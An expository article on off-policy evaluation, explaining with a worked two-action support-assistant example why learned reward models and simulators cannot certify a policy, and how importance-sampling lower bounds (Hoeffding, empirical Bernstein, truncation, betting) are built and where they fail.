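# Why learned reward models cannot by themselves certify a policy from logged data

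## What it takes to certify a policy from recorded data

Off-policy evaluation uses the records of an old way of making decisions to estimate how well a new one would work. It belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies systems that choose actions and learn from the results. Such a system follows a *policy*, a rule that sets the probability of each available action given what the system observes. A hospital's dosing protocol is a policy, and so is the program that picks an advertisement for each visitor to a website. The *logging policy* is the one that chose the actions in the records. The *target policy* is the new one, which its designers have not yet run. They want to know how good it is before they switch, because a bad policy causes harm while it is in use.

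Each record holds what the system observed, the action it took and the resulting reward. In a one-step problem, called a "contextual bandit", each record is independent of the others. For example, a visitor sees an advertisement and either clicks or doesn't, with no effect on the next visitor. In a many-step problem, each action changes the situation for the next, as when a doctor adjusts a drug over several weeks. A complete run of observations, actions and rewards is a *trajectory*, and the sum of its rewards, often with later ones counting for less, is its *return*. The *value* of a policy, written $V$ below, is its expected return when it runs in the real environment. Many-step problems are harder to evaluate from logs because small differences between the evaluated policy and the logging policy at each step can compound into trajectories that the logging policy almost never produces.

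### A two-action example

Take a small invented case. A support assistant can answer each request in one of two ways: A, a short fix, or B, a long and reassuring explanation. Success means that the customer's problem is solved. A succeeds 60% of the time and B 40%. The logging policy picks B for 5% of requests, and the target policy picks it for 90%. The true values are then

$$V_{\text{old}} = 0.95 \times 0.6 + 0.05 \times 0.4 = 0.59, \qquad V_{\text{new}} = 0.10 \times 0.6 + 0.90 \times 0.4 = 0.42.$$

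Switching to the new policy would mean 17 fewer solved problems in every hundred requests. The designers know none of these success rates. They have a log, in which about fifty of every thousand requests got answer B, and a *learned reward model*, a fitted function that predicts how good an action is. It predicts 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B. The prediction is exactly right for A, which makes up 95% of the log, but badly wrong for B, which the new policy would mostly choose.

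### Where the reward model comes from

A reward model can go wrong like this without anybody being careless. The usual recipe shows people two responses to the same prompt and asks which is better. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, set out the standard model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry. It supposes that every response $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden score $r(x,y)$, and that

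$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}},$$

where $y \succ y'$ means that the rater prefers $y$. A score gap of 0.2 makes the better response win about 55% of the time, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting means searching for the score function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which amounts to logistic regression on differences in score. The same formula works for whole trajectories in place of single responses: *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses it that way and fits a separate reward model for each user.

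Designers can also infer a reward function from an expert's demonstrations. They look for one under which the expert's behaviour scores better than the alternatives, but many different reward functions usually pass that test.

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score changes no prediction. Scores of 0.6 and 0.8 fit the comparisons as well as 5.6 and 5.8. A raw score therefore can't be read as a success rate until someone ties the scale to real outcomes, which the example generously assumes has been done. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when people's choices don't follow the formula, the fit settles on the closest match the model family allows, with closeness weighted by how often each pair appeared in the comparisons, so pairs that raters seldom saw have little effect. More data of the same kind improves the match to the raters'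 choices but doesn't reduce the gap between those choices and the outcome.

That gap may be large. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that preference labels are judgments people make under instructions and time pressure. A rater may favour a longer response because it looks more helpful, or a confident one that is wrong. Raters who like long explanations would produce the error in the example.

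The designers also need a *simulator*, a program that takes a situation and an action and generates what happens next. Engineers write it by hand or fit it to the logs. The designers can then run the target policy in the simulator as often as they like and average the reward model's scores. That average is a *direct estimate* of the policy's value, made without any real outcomes from that policy.

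### The certificate

What the designers need before switching is a floor under the new policy's value. A high predicted value is not enough, in the view of *Bootstrapping with Models* (2016): the requirement is a lower bound that is correct at a level of confidence fixed in advance. Formally, a *certificate* comes from a procedure that takes the data $D$ and an error level $\delta$ and returns a number $L$ such that

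$$P\big(L(D,\delta) \le V\big) \ge 1-\delta$$

whatever the real environment is, so long as it meets the stated assumptions. With $\delta = 0.05$, the procedure may put the floor too high for at most one dataset in twenty.

The probability here is over the random sampling of the data. $V$ is a fixed number, and once the log is collected $L$ is fixed too, so the floor is either correct or it isn't. Thomas (2015), in the doctoral dissertation *Safe Reinforcement Learning*, warns against a common mistake: if the procedure returns 0.8 at the 95% level, it is wrong to report that the policy will achieve at least 0.8 with probability 0.95. The correct report is that 0.8 is a 95% confidence lower bound, where the confidence level describes how often the procedure errs.

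Most of the difficulty comes from requiring the guarantee to hold "whatever the real environment is". Wang (2026), in *The Certification Exponent*, studies procedures that process logged episodes as they arrive and may at some point declare the target policy better than the logging policy. Wang calls such a procedure sound if it makes a false declaration with probability at most $\delta$ in every environment that could have produced logs under the known logging policy. These include environments that differ from the real one only in situations the log never reaches. In the two-action example the new policy is worse, so a sound procedure with $\delta = 0.05$ approves it at most 5% of the time, even if the log grows forever. This limit holds without any prior information about B.

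A sound procedure will fail to certify some good policies because the log lacks the evidence. This can happen when the target policy takes actions that the logging policy never took. The log has no information about the rewards of those actions, so a sound procedure has to allow for the worst possible reward on each. Wang generated 40 random problems of this sort. Certification was impossible in 26 of them, and in 18 of those 26 the target policy really was better.

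The guarantee depends as much on its assumptions as on the formula. These typically include independent records, outcomes within a known range, known action probabilities for the logging policy, and a world that stays the same between logging and deployment. Thomas gives two examples where the world changes: a robot whose joints have worn since it collected the data, and a bacterium that has since become resistant to the drug under study. In either case the guarantee no longer holds, and the failure cannot be detected from $L$.

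Thomas also distinguishes exact methods, whose error rate is at most $\delta$ under the stated assumptions, from approximate ones. Approximate methods make a further assumption, such as that an average is normally distributed, and have an error rate of roughly $\delta$. Thomas compared the two by computing 95% lower bounds on the mean of a skewed distribution, a million times for each sample size. The exact bounds never exceeded the true mean. A bound from the bootstrap, a method that resamples the data, exceeded it somewhat more than 5% of the time. Only exact methods meet the definition above, but approximate methods need far less data and may be the sensible choice where an occasional extra error is tolerable.

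A valid lower bound on a policy's performance is easy to give, because if outcomes lie between 0 and 1, "at least 0" is never wrong. A bound high enough to support a decision requires data. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, by Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, the user chooses a minimum performance and a $\delta$, and the algorithm returns a policy below the minimum with probability at most $\delta$. For the support assistant, the natural minimum is 0.59, the old policy's performance.

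### Numbers that look like certificates

A point estimate is a best guess with no guarantee. Thomas's dissertation gives both a point estimate and a lower confidence bound for a digital marketing example. Under the logging policy, 0.432% of advertisements drew a click. From 100,000 logged trajectories, the point estimate for the new policy was 0.484%, a relative gain of about 12%, while the 95% lower bound was 0.447%, which supported a gain of only about 3.5%. The figure that Thomas treats as the truth was 0.4957%, so the estimate was slightly low and switching policies would have raised the click rate. Such a check is possible only in test problems. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, could make it in a similar marketing test because they used a simulator fitted to data from a large company's website, where they could run the new policy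 a million times.

Point estimates and bounds can also lead to different decisions. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026) tests policies that must keep a cost within a budget, and two of its tasks look safe by point estimate yet fail to certify. In one, every training run stayed within budget, but the bound exceeded it by 1.1. In the other, two of the five runs had costs of 59.1 and 27.6, while the rest ranged from 4.7 to 7.3, and the average hid the difference. Withholding the certificate seems overly cautious in the first task and justified in the second, but someone who saw only the averages could not have told the two apart.

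A ranking of policies is an even weaker guarantee, because it can be correct while every policy on the list is worse than the one in use. *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting* (Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues, 2020) addresses the separate problem of choosing among candidates, for one-step decisions, by computing a lower bound on each candidate's value. The bound, rather than the selection itself, could justify deployment.

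High average accuracy misleads in another way, because it covers only the cases in the test set. Picking the preferred response in most held-out comparisons shows only that a reward model usually ranks similar pairs correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy that needs three separate checks: pairwise accuracy, calibration and the behaviour that results when a system uses the model. Even together, these checks would not produce a number $L$ with a known error rate.

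An interval around the estimate comes closer to certifying a policy. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes off-policy evaluation as a check before deployment. It treats a narrow interval centred above the logging policy's value as a sign that the switch is safe, and a wide interval, or one that overlaps zero, as a sign that the data cannot support a claim. Zero seems the wrong threshold, because an interval from 0.35 to 0.50 for the support assistant would exclude zero and still be a reason to keep the old policy. The lower end has to exceed the old policy's value of 0.59. Even then, a lower bound on the average does not guarantee the same value for each group within it. In *PERRY*, Mandyam, Meng and colleagues (2025) use one method for the value across all patients and another for the value for patients who start in a particular state.

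### Three ways to be wrong

A direct estimate can miss the true value for three reasons, and a little algebra keeps them apart. Write $V(P,r)$ for the target policy's value when $P$ governs what happens after each action and $r$ gives the reward. The real world has $P$ and $r$; the designers have a simulator $\hat P$ and a reward model $\hat r$. If $\hat V_m$ is the average score over $m$ simulated runs, then

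$$\hat V_m - V = \underbrace{\hat V_m - V(\hat P,\hat r)}_{\text{too few samples}} + \underbrace{V(\hat P,\hat r) - V(\hat P, r)}_{\text{wrong reward model}} + \underbrace{V(\hat P, r) - V(P,r)}_{\text{wrong simulator}}.$$

Running more simulations shrinks the first term. When returns lie between 0 and 1, a million independent runs bring its standard error down to 0.0005 or less. The other two terms do not contain $m$, so more runs do not reduce them. An ordinary confidence interval around the simulated average covers only the first term, so a prediction can be reported to three decimal places and be wrong in the first. The terms can also cancel. If the reward model scores the policy too high and the simulator predicts outcomes that are too poor, the estimated total may still be right, but that agreement would be no reason to trust either on the next policy.

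Real records suffer from small samples too, and it isn't possible to collect a million more overnight. A log of 20 support requests has a 36% chance of containing no B. With fifty B's, the observed success rate will typically be off by about seven percentage points. A certificate from real outcomes has to allow for this sampling error, which *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (2020) gives as the reason point estimates from logs can be far off in difficult cases.

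Simulator error is negligible in the support example, because only the arrival of the next request needs simulating, but it is substantial in many-step problems. Mandyam and colleagues write the target policy's value as the simulator's estimate plus a discrepancy, which is the real return minus the simulated return under that policy. The discrepancy depends on the real return, which synthetic trajectories cannot supply, no matter how many the designers generate.

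### Logged outcomes and logged scores

Two logs can have the same format, with columns for the request, the answer and a number between 0 and 1. In the first log, the number records whether the problem was solved, and in the second it is the reward model's score for the answer. A method that computes a lower bound from logged numbers, for instance by reweighting them towards the target policy, will run on either log. It bounds the policy's success rate when given the first log, but only its average score when given the second. A valid lower bound on the average score can be well above the true success rate, since B scores 0.8 and succeeds 40% of the time.

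The same caution applies when the designers do run the new policy. *CORE-RL* (2026) runs each policy for 10,000 evaluation episodes under each disturbance, then certifies it with a high-confidence lower bound on what the paper calls a surrogate reward. This avoids having to infer one policy's results from another's. However, the bound is only informative about real outcomes to the extent that the surrogate tracks them, and running more episodes does not show how well it does. *Certified Safety Curation* notes a further limit, which is that bounds from executed episodes need interaction that an offline setting may not permit.

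Even a "true" outcome is one that people decided to record. Thomas concedes that a guarantee of improvement leaves open whether the formal definition of "good" matches what the users wanted. A support desk that logs closed tickets as solved problems has this difficulty even without a reward model.

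## Lower bounds from reweighted real outcomes

The support assistant's log contains real outcomes for answer B, but only about one request in twenty got B, while the new policy would give it to eighteen in twenty. *Importance sampling* corrects for this difference by giving each recorded outcome for B a weight of 18 and each recorded outcome for A a weight of about 0.1. It requires only the recorded outcomes and both policies' action probabilities, without a reward model or simulator.

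### Reweighting the log

Write $q(\tau)$ for the probability that the logging policy produces the trajectory $\tau$, and $p(\tau)$ for the target policy's probability of producing it. The *importance weight* of the trajectory is $W = p(\tau)/q(\tau)$. Both probabilities multiply the policy's chances of taking the recorded actions by the environment's chances of responding as it did. The environment responds in the same way whichever policy is acting, so its factors cancel:

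$$W = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $s_t$ is what the system observed at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action it took. The designers can compute this without knowing anything about how customers behave. They multiply each trajectory's return $R$ by its weight to get a weighted return $X = WR$, and the average of these over the log is the importance-sampling estimate of $V$.

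The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many possible logs is exactly $V$:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = \sum_{\tau:\,q(\tau)>0} q(\tau)\,\frac{p(\tau)}{q(\tau)}\,R(\tau) = \sum_{\tau:\,q(\tau)>0} p(\tau)\,R(\tau) = V.$$

The last step requires *overlap*, which means that the logging policy must have some chance of taking every action that the target policy can take. Otherwise the sum leaves out some of the target policy's trajectories. Setting $R = 1$ in the same formula shows that the weights average 1 under overlap, which will be useful later as a check.

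In the support example, B has weight $0.90/0.05 = 18$ and A has weight $0.10/0.95 \approx 0.105$. A solved request that got B contributes 18 to the average, a solved request that got A contributes 0.105, and an unsolved request contributes 0. The expected contribution is $0.05 \times 0.4 \times 18 + 0.95 \times 0.6 \times 0.105 = 0.36 + 0.06 = 0.42$, which is the true value of the new policy.

Reweighting increases the variance of the estimate. Solved B's make up 2% of the log but supply six-sevenths of the estimate, so with 10,000 logged requests, most of the estimate depends on about 200 of them. The standard error is about 0.025, compared with 0.005 for 10,000 runs of the new policy itself. A common summary of this loss of precision is the *effective sample size*, the number of records divided by the mean squared weight. Here the mean squared weight is $0.05 \times 18^2 + 0.95 \times 0.105^2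 \approx 16.2$, so by this measure 10,000 logged requests are equivalent to about 617 requests answered by the new policy.

### From an average to a lower bound

A concentration inequality limits how far a sample average is likely to stray from the true mean. Thomas and colleagues apply several to the weighted returns, which are independent, never negative and no larger than some maximum $b$. For the support assistant, $b = 18$. The best known is Hoeffding's inequality, by which, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

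$$V \ge \bar X - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}},$$

where $\bar X$ is the average weighted return and $n$ the number of trajectories. The amount subtracted depends on the largest value that *could* occur and ignores how much the data actually vary. Maurer and Pontil's empirical Bernstein inequality uses the sample variance $s^2$ as well:

$$V \ge \bar X - \sqrt{\frac{2 s^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7b\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}.$$

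The maximum now appears only in the last term, which shrinks as $1/n$ rather than $1/\sqrt n$, so a large $b$ matters less as the log grows.

Anderson's inequality does away with $b$. Sort the weighted returns from smallest to largest as $z_1, \dots, z_n$, with $z_0 = 0$. Then

$$V \ge z_n - \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} (z_{i+1} - z_i)\,\min\!\left(1,\; \frac{i}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}\right).$$

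The formula amounts to setting the largest few weighted returns to zero and averaging again. The square root gives the share of returns to set to zero. The calculation uses only observed values, but all the trajectories must come from a single logging policy.

Suppose that the proportions in the log happen to match the true probabilities exactly. The 95% lower bounds on the new policy's value of 0.42 are then:

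| Inequality | 1,000 requests | 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding | −0.28 | 0.20 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.05 | 0.34 |
| Anderson | 0.06 | 0.18 |

With 1,000 requests, the bounds barely improve on zero, if at all, and a success rate cannot be lower than zero anyway. Anderson's bound does badly at 10,000 requests because it discards the top 1.4% of the weighted returns, which here are two-thirds of the solved B's.

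The bad policy correctly fails to get a certificate under any of these inequalities. The choice of inequality matters more for a good policy. If the reward model had been right that B succeeds 80% of the time, the new policy's value would be 0.78 and the old policy's 0.61. With 10,000 requests, the empirical Bernstein bound would be about 0.67, which is above 0.61 and so enough to justify the switch. Hoeffding's bound would be 0.56, so the designers would keep the worse policy.

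### How the weights grow with the number of steps

The weight of a trajectory is the product of one factor per step. If the assistant makes the same choice five times in a row, with the same probabilities each time, the largest weight becomes $18^5$, about 1.9 million, and the mean squared weight becomes $16.2^5$, about 1.1 million. A log of 10,000 trajectories then amounts to about a hundredth of an effective run. The designers would need about 690 million trajectories to get back to 617 effective runs.

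These numbers arise because the new policy picks B five times in a row in 59% of its trajectories, while the old policy does so in about one in 3.2 million. The log is full of trajectories that the new policy would hardly ever produce.

A log this short also makes the problem hard to detect. Designers usually estimate the effective sample size from the weights they have, as $(\sum W_i)^2 / \sum W_i^2$, which is never less than 1. This estimate is most misleading when the log lacks the trajectories that matter most, here those with four or more B's. About three-quarters of logs of 10,000 five-step trajectories would contain none of these, and in a typical log without them the estimate is about 14, more than a thousand times too high.

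Thomas shows the same growth in a gridworld, a small maze in which a program moves one square at a time. The logging policy chose among four directions at random for up to 100 steps, so a weight could be as large as about $4^{100}$, or $10^{60}$. Across 500,000 trajectories, the largest weighted return was only 68. The average was 0.900, which matched the true value to three decimal places, but roughly 70% of the weighted returns were close to zero. On a small log, an unbiased estimate of this kind is usually too low and occasionally much too high.

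*Per-decision* importance sampling reduces variance somewhat. An action at step 5 cannot affect a reward at step 2, so the method weights each reward using only the actions up to that point. Early rewards are multiplied by fewer ratios, but the last reward is still multiplied by all of them. In the gridworld, most of the return came from reaching the goal at the end, and the largest observed value fell only from 68 to 60.

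### Cutting off the upper tail

The first two inequalities are useless for long trajectories, because $b$ is enormous even if no weighted return ever comes near it. Thomas and colleagues removed the dependence on $b$ by choosing a threshold $c$ and replacing every weighted return above $c$ with $c$, so that $Y = \min(X, c)$.

Cutting values down can only lower their mean, so $\mathbb{E}[Y] \le \mathbb{E}[X] = V$. Any number below $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ is therefore also below $V$. Since $Y$ lies between 0 and $c$, the empirical Bernstein inequality applies to it with $c$ in place of $b$:

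$$V \ge \bar Y - \sqrt{\frac{2 s_Y^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{n}} - \frac{7c\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)},$$

with $s_Y^2$ the sample variance of the cut values. The trick works in one direction only. An upper bound on $\mathbb{E}[Y]$ could easily lie below $V$.

When several logging policies produced the data, each trajectory can have its own threshold $c_i$. The proof divides each $Y_i$ by its $c_i$ so that all the values lie between 0 and 1, applies the inequality to the scaled values, and converts the result back.

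A low threshold removes real value from the average, and a high one brings back the penalty for a large range. Trying many thresholds and keeping the one with the highest bound would break the guarantee. The inequality requires a $c$ fixed independently of the data, and when a threshold is picked for its high bound, that bound is partly due to chance. Thomas classes an earlier method by Bottou and colleagues as approximate because its cutoff, the fifth-largest weight in the log, depends on the data.

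The exact version splits the log and uses one part to choose the threshold. For each candidate $c$, the designers take the mean and variance of the cut values in that part and predict the bound on the rest. They keep the $c$ with the highest prediction, then compute the actual bound from the remaining trajectories, which had no influence on the choice. Thomas and colleagues use one-twentieth of the data to choose $c$, and the dissertation uses one-fifth. Both call the rule ad hoc. A poor choice lowers the bound but doesn't make it invalid.

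Their first test used a simplified version of the mountain-car problem, in which an underpowered car has to back up one slope to gain the speed to climb the other. Trajectories lasted 20 steps, and the largest possible weighted return was about $10^{9.4}$, well over a billion. Among 100,000 trajectories the largest that occurred was about 316, and the average was 0.191. The 95% lower bounds were:

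| Method | Lower bound |
|---|---|
| Truncated bound | 0.154 |
| Anderson | 0.055 |
| Empirical Bernstein | −129,703 |
| Hoeffding | −5,831,000 |

The best threshold was around 100. With the threshold at the largest possible value, the truncated bound becomes the empirical Bernstein bound and falls to −129,703. The whole improvement therefore comes from cutting off a range of values that hardly ever occur. Truncation would not improve the bound for the support assistant's single-step log at 10,000 requests, because the largest value there is common. It occurs with every solved B, which is one request in fifty.

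The second test involved showing advertisements to users who made up to 20 visits to a large company's website. The old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per user and the new one 0.086, an improvement of about 12%. With 2 million trajectories from the old policy, the truncated bound reached 0.077, just enough to show that the new policy was better. Hoeffding's bound never rose above −22. Thomas and colleagues thought the guaranteed gain might be too small to justify the cost of switching, so they collected 3 million more trajectories, which raised the truncated bound to 0.0803.

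The users came from the fitted simulator mentioned earlier, so the assumptions behind the bound held automatically. The test is good evidence that the bound is tight enough to use on a realistic amount of data, but not that the assumptions hold on a live website. It took 2 million users to certify that a 12% improvement was an improvement at all, although a site with several hundred thousand visitors a day could collect that many fairly quickly.

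### Bounds that allow unlimited weights

Some problems have no largest weight. A robot may draw the force it applies from a bell curve, and if the target policy's curve is wider than the logging policy's, the weight grows without limit in the tails. *Policy Optimization via Importance Sampling* (Metelli, Faccio and colleagues, 2018) requires only that the mean squared weight be finite, which for two bell curves means that the target's variance must be less than twice the logging policy's. The mean squared weight, written $d_2$, is the exponential of the *2-Rényi divergence*, an information-theoretic measure of how different two distributions are. The value of $d_2$ is 1 when the policies are identical and grows as they become more different.

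For returns between 0 and 1, the variance of the importance-sampling estimate is at most $d_2/n$. Cantelli's inequality, which turns a variance into a one-sided bound, then gives

$$V \ge \bar X - \sqrt{\frac{(1-\delta)\,d_2}{\delta\, n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Since $n/d_2$ is the effective sample size, the penalty depends on the log only through that one number. With 617 effective requests and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound for the support assistant is about 0.24, a little better than Hoeffding's.

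The bound is weak when $\delta$ is small, because $\delta$ is in the denominator of the penalty. At $\delta = 0.001$ the penalty rises to 1.27 and the bound is useless, while Hoeffding's bound still gives about 0.09. The bound also depends on $d_2$, which is an average over the situations the system meets. The support designers can compute it exactly because their two policies treat every request alike. In most problems, designers would have to estimate it from the log, and the guarantee would then depend on the estimate. Metelli and colleagues use the bound mainly to guide a learning algorithm, keeping new policies close enough to the old one for the data to be informative.

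### Self-normalised weights and the bootstrap

Another response to wild weights is to divide by their sum instead of by the number of records:

$$\hat V_{\text{SN}} = \frac{\sum_i W_i R_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

This *self-normalised* estimate is a weighted average of real returns, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. One very large weight can no longer push it to 68 when the true value is at most 1. For the support assistant, it reduces the standard error at 10,000 requests from 0.025 to 0.020. Running the new policy 617 times would give the same standard error, and the formula for the effective sample size comes from equating these two standard errors.

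Normalizing the weights biases the estimate. With a single record, the weight cancels, leaving the return observed under the logging policy. Thomas points out that the estimate therefore starts as an estimate of the logging policy's value and moves towards the target policy's value as data accumulate.

Kuzborskij and colleagues derive a lower bound that allows for this. For one-step problems, and for any $x \ge 2$, it has the form

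$$V \ge \beta\,(\hat V_{\text{SN}} - \varepsilon) - \sqrt{\frac{x}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-x}$, where negative results count as zero. For 95% confidence, $x$ is about 3.7. The term $\varepsilon$ measures how much the estimate would move if a record's action were drawn afresh. The factor $\beta$, which is at most 1, shrinks the estimate to make up for the bias, and it falls as the policies diverge. The last term covers chance in which requests arrived. The designers compute $\beta$ and $\varepsilon$ by repeatedly redrawing the logging policy's actions for the recorded requests. Since the redraws involve only the policy's own probabilities, the method needs no model of customers.

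Kuzborskij and colleagues report tighter intervals than competing methods on synthetic and real datasets. However, their proof assumes that every situation has exactly one correct action, with reward 1, and that all other actions have reward 0. This assumption fits classification, where each example has one right label. It would fit the support desk only if exactly one of A and B could solve each request, which seems unlikely for real customers.

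The approximate method, the *bootstrap*, places fewer requirements on the problem. The designers draw $n$ trajectories from the log at random, allowing repeats, and recompute the estimate. They do this about 2,000 times and take a low percentile of the results as the bound, with corrections for bias and skew. The bootstrap works with both self-normalised and ordinary weights. In Thomas's experiments on the gridworld, the mountain car and the advertisements, the bootstrap with self-normalised per-decision weights consistently gave the tightest bounds. The exact methods again made almost no errors.

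The combination failed when the new policy was worse than the old one. On short logs, its lower bound exceeded the new policy's true value far more than 5% of the time, because the self-normalised estimate was still close to the old policy's value. Thomas defends the method on the ground that such a bound seldom exceeds the old policy's value, so it would seldom lead anyone to declare a false improvement. This defence is fair when the question is whether to replace the old policy, but it doesn't help when the new policy must meet an absolute requirement, such as solving at least half of all requests. The old policy's value is 0.59 and the new one's is 0.42, so a bound close to the old policy's value can approve the new policy even though it fails the requirement.

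### Checking the log more than once

All of these bounds require the designers to fix the size of the log in advance and compute the bound once. In practice, when the bound is too low, they collect more data and compute another, as Thomas and colleagues did in the advertising test. Each bound has a 5% chance of error, so the chance that at least one is wrong is larger than 5%.

An automated system can check its bounds thousands of times. In *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits*, Jagerman, Markov and de Rijke (2020) describe an algorithm that learns a new policy while an older one serves users. After every interaction, it computes an empirical Bernstein lower bound for the new policy and an upper bound for the deployed one, and it switches when the lower bound is at least as high as the upper. For the range, it uses the largest reward divided by the smallest logging probability,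 which would be 20 for the support assistant. They prove that at any given time the algorithm avoids deploying a worse policy with probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, but this guarantee covers each moment separately and not the whole run. The inequality also assumes that the policy was chosen independently of the records used for the bound, but the algorithm trains the new policy on those same records. Choosing the best of many candidates on one log violates the same assumption.

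The simple remedy for repeated checks is to divide $\delta$ among them, so that ten checks at 0.5% each have a total chance of error of at most 5%. Newer *anytime-valid* bounds, many of them based on betting, remove the need to plan the checks in advance.

Take a candidate value $m$ between 0 and 1, and imagine a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets that weighted returns will average more than $m$. Before each record the gambler picks a stake $\lambda_i$ between 0 and 1, and the record then multiplies the gambler's money by $1 + \lambda_i (X_i - m)$. After $n$ records the gambler has

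$$K_n(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_i (X_i - m)\big).$$

The gambler's money can't go below zero, because $X_i$ is never negative. If $m$ is the true value, the gambler can't profit on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the money *ever* reaches $1/\delta$ is at most $\delta$. So if one dollar has grown to twenty, the designers can reject $m$ at the 95% level. With the same stakes for every candidate, a smaller $m$ always leaves the gambler richer, so the rejected values run from zero up to some point $L$, which is the lower bound.

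The bound stays valid however often the designers check and whenever they stop, a property it shares with Wang's sound procedures from the previous section. It also doesn't require the largest possible weight $b$, which caused problems above. For the support assistant, again with proportions that match the true ones, a constant stake of 0.011 gives a lower bound of about 0.36 at 10,000 requests. At 1,000 requests, a stake of 0.045 gives 0.26, compared with 0.05 from the empirical Bernstein bound. These stakes are close to the best possible, and nobody would know them in advance. A stake of 0.011 at 1,000 requests gives only 0.12. In practice, the gambler adjusts the stake using earlier records, which is allowed as long as each stake is set before its own record comes in.

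### Missing actions and wrong probabilities

Suppose now that the old policy never used B at all. Overlap fails, and the importance-sampling estimate leaves out everything the new policy would earn by choosing B:

$$\mathbb{E}[X] = V - \sum_{\tau:\,q(\tau)=0} p(\tau)\,R(\tau) \le V.$$

If returns can't be negative, the missing sum can't be either, so the estimate is too low on average. Thomas and colleagues prove that a lower bound on $\mathbb{E}[X]$ is then still a lower bound on $V$. In the example, every request got A, with a weight of $0.10/1 = 0.1$, so the weighted returns average 0.06. A lower bound just under 0.06 is valid but of little use when the true value is 0.42. The truncated bound and the betting bound remain valid for the same reason.

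The same calculation doesn't give a valid upper bound. From 10,000 requests, Hoeffding's inequality would put it at about 0.061, far below the truth. Thomas recommends computing upper bounds by reversing the returns before weighting them, mainly to avoid heavy tails on the wrong side, and this also fixes the error here. Reversing the returns means reweighting failures, $1-R$, instead of successes. By the argument above, this gives a valid lower bound on the failure rate, and subtracting that from 1 gives a valid upper bound on the success rate. Failures among the A's contribute 0.04, so the upper bound is about 0.96. The log then places the new policy's value between 0.06 and 0.96. The range is this wide because 90% of the time the policy would choose an action nobody has tried.

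The condition that returns can't be negative is easy to overlook. If the log records harm as a negative return, it may be missing the harmful trajectories, which makes the policy look better. Before they apply the weights, the designers have to shift the scale so that the worst possible return is zero.

Self-normalising the weights removes this protection entirely. Every weight here is 0.1, so the weights cancel and the estimate is A's success rate, 0.6, however large the log is. Thomas gives a similar counterexample and advises against these estimators when overlap is in doubt. The bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues does better than the estimate alone, because its factor $\beta$ would be about 0.1 here, which would lower 0.6 to about 0.06.

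Wrong action probabilities are more dangerous than missing actions, because they can push a lower bound above the true value. Suppose the old policy actually gave B to 10% of requests, but the log records the probability as 5%. Each solved B still gets a weight of 18, but the log contains twice as many of them as it would if the recorded probability were right. The weighted returns now average about 0.78, and the empirical Bernstein bound from 10,000 requests is about 0.67. That bound is above the old policy's value of 0.58, so the designers would approve a new policy whose true value is only 0.42. The log contains as many solved B's as it would if the old policy gave B to 5% of requests and B succeeded 80% of the time, so the formula gives nearly the same bound in both cases.

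The average weight can reveal both faults in a one-step problem with a few thousand records, and it is easy to compute. It should be close to 1, but here it is about 1.9, and with B missing from the log it would be 0.1. The check is much less informative for long trajectories. In the five-step version of the support task, even with full overlap and correct probabilities, most logs of 10,000 trajectories would have an average weight of around 0.08, because trajectories with large weights are too rare to appear in them.

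## What a simulator and a learned reward estimate

Importance sampling needs real outcomes for the actions the new policy would take, and the log may contain few. The direct estimate can be computed without them by averaging the reward model's scores over simulated runs of the new policy.

Developers of language models can often skip the simulator because they can run the new model on stored prompts. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) points out that generating responses is cheap but grading them by expert judgment or business results is expensive. Developers therefore have another language model, the "judge", score the responses. The average score is a direct estimate, because the judge's scores are still predictions of those grades.

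### What more simulation can fix

The reward model predicts 0.6 for A and 0.8 for B, so the direct estimate of the new policy's value is

$$0.10 \times 0.6 + 0.90 \times 0.8 = 0.78.$$

The same calculation gives 0.61 for the old policy. The designers would expect the new policy to solve 17 more problems per hundred requests, but it would solve 17 fewer.

The estimate is 0.36 above the true value of 0.42. Of the three error terms from the first section, simulator error is zero here, because both policies treat every request alike. Reward error is the overestimate for B times the share of requests that get B, or $0.90 \times 0.4 = 0.36$. What remains is Monte Carlo error, the chance variation from running a limited number of simulations:

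| Simulated requests | Monte Carlo standard error | Simulator error | Reward error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.006 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00006 | 0 | 0.36 |

With a million runs, an ordinary 95% lower bound on the average score would be about 0.7799. This is a correct bound on the reward model's average prediction for the new policy, but anyone who mistook it for a bound on the success rate would approve a policy that is worse than the old one.

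Simulator error behaves the same way. Suppose the company also subtracts 0.2 from the reward for each follow-up question. The simulator generates a follow-up after 10% of B answers, but real customers ask one after 50%. The estimate is then too high by a further $0.90 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.072$. More runs would not reduce this error, because they would only measure the simulator's 10% rate more precisely.

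### Two worlds with the same inputs

No procedure, however careful, can turn the same reward model and simulator into a valid lower bound. This holds even for procedures that subtract a safety margin, compare several reward models or discard suspicious scores.

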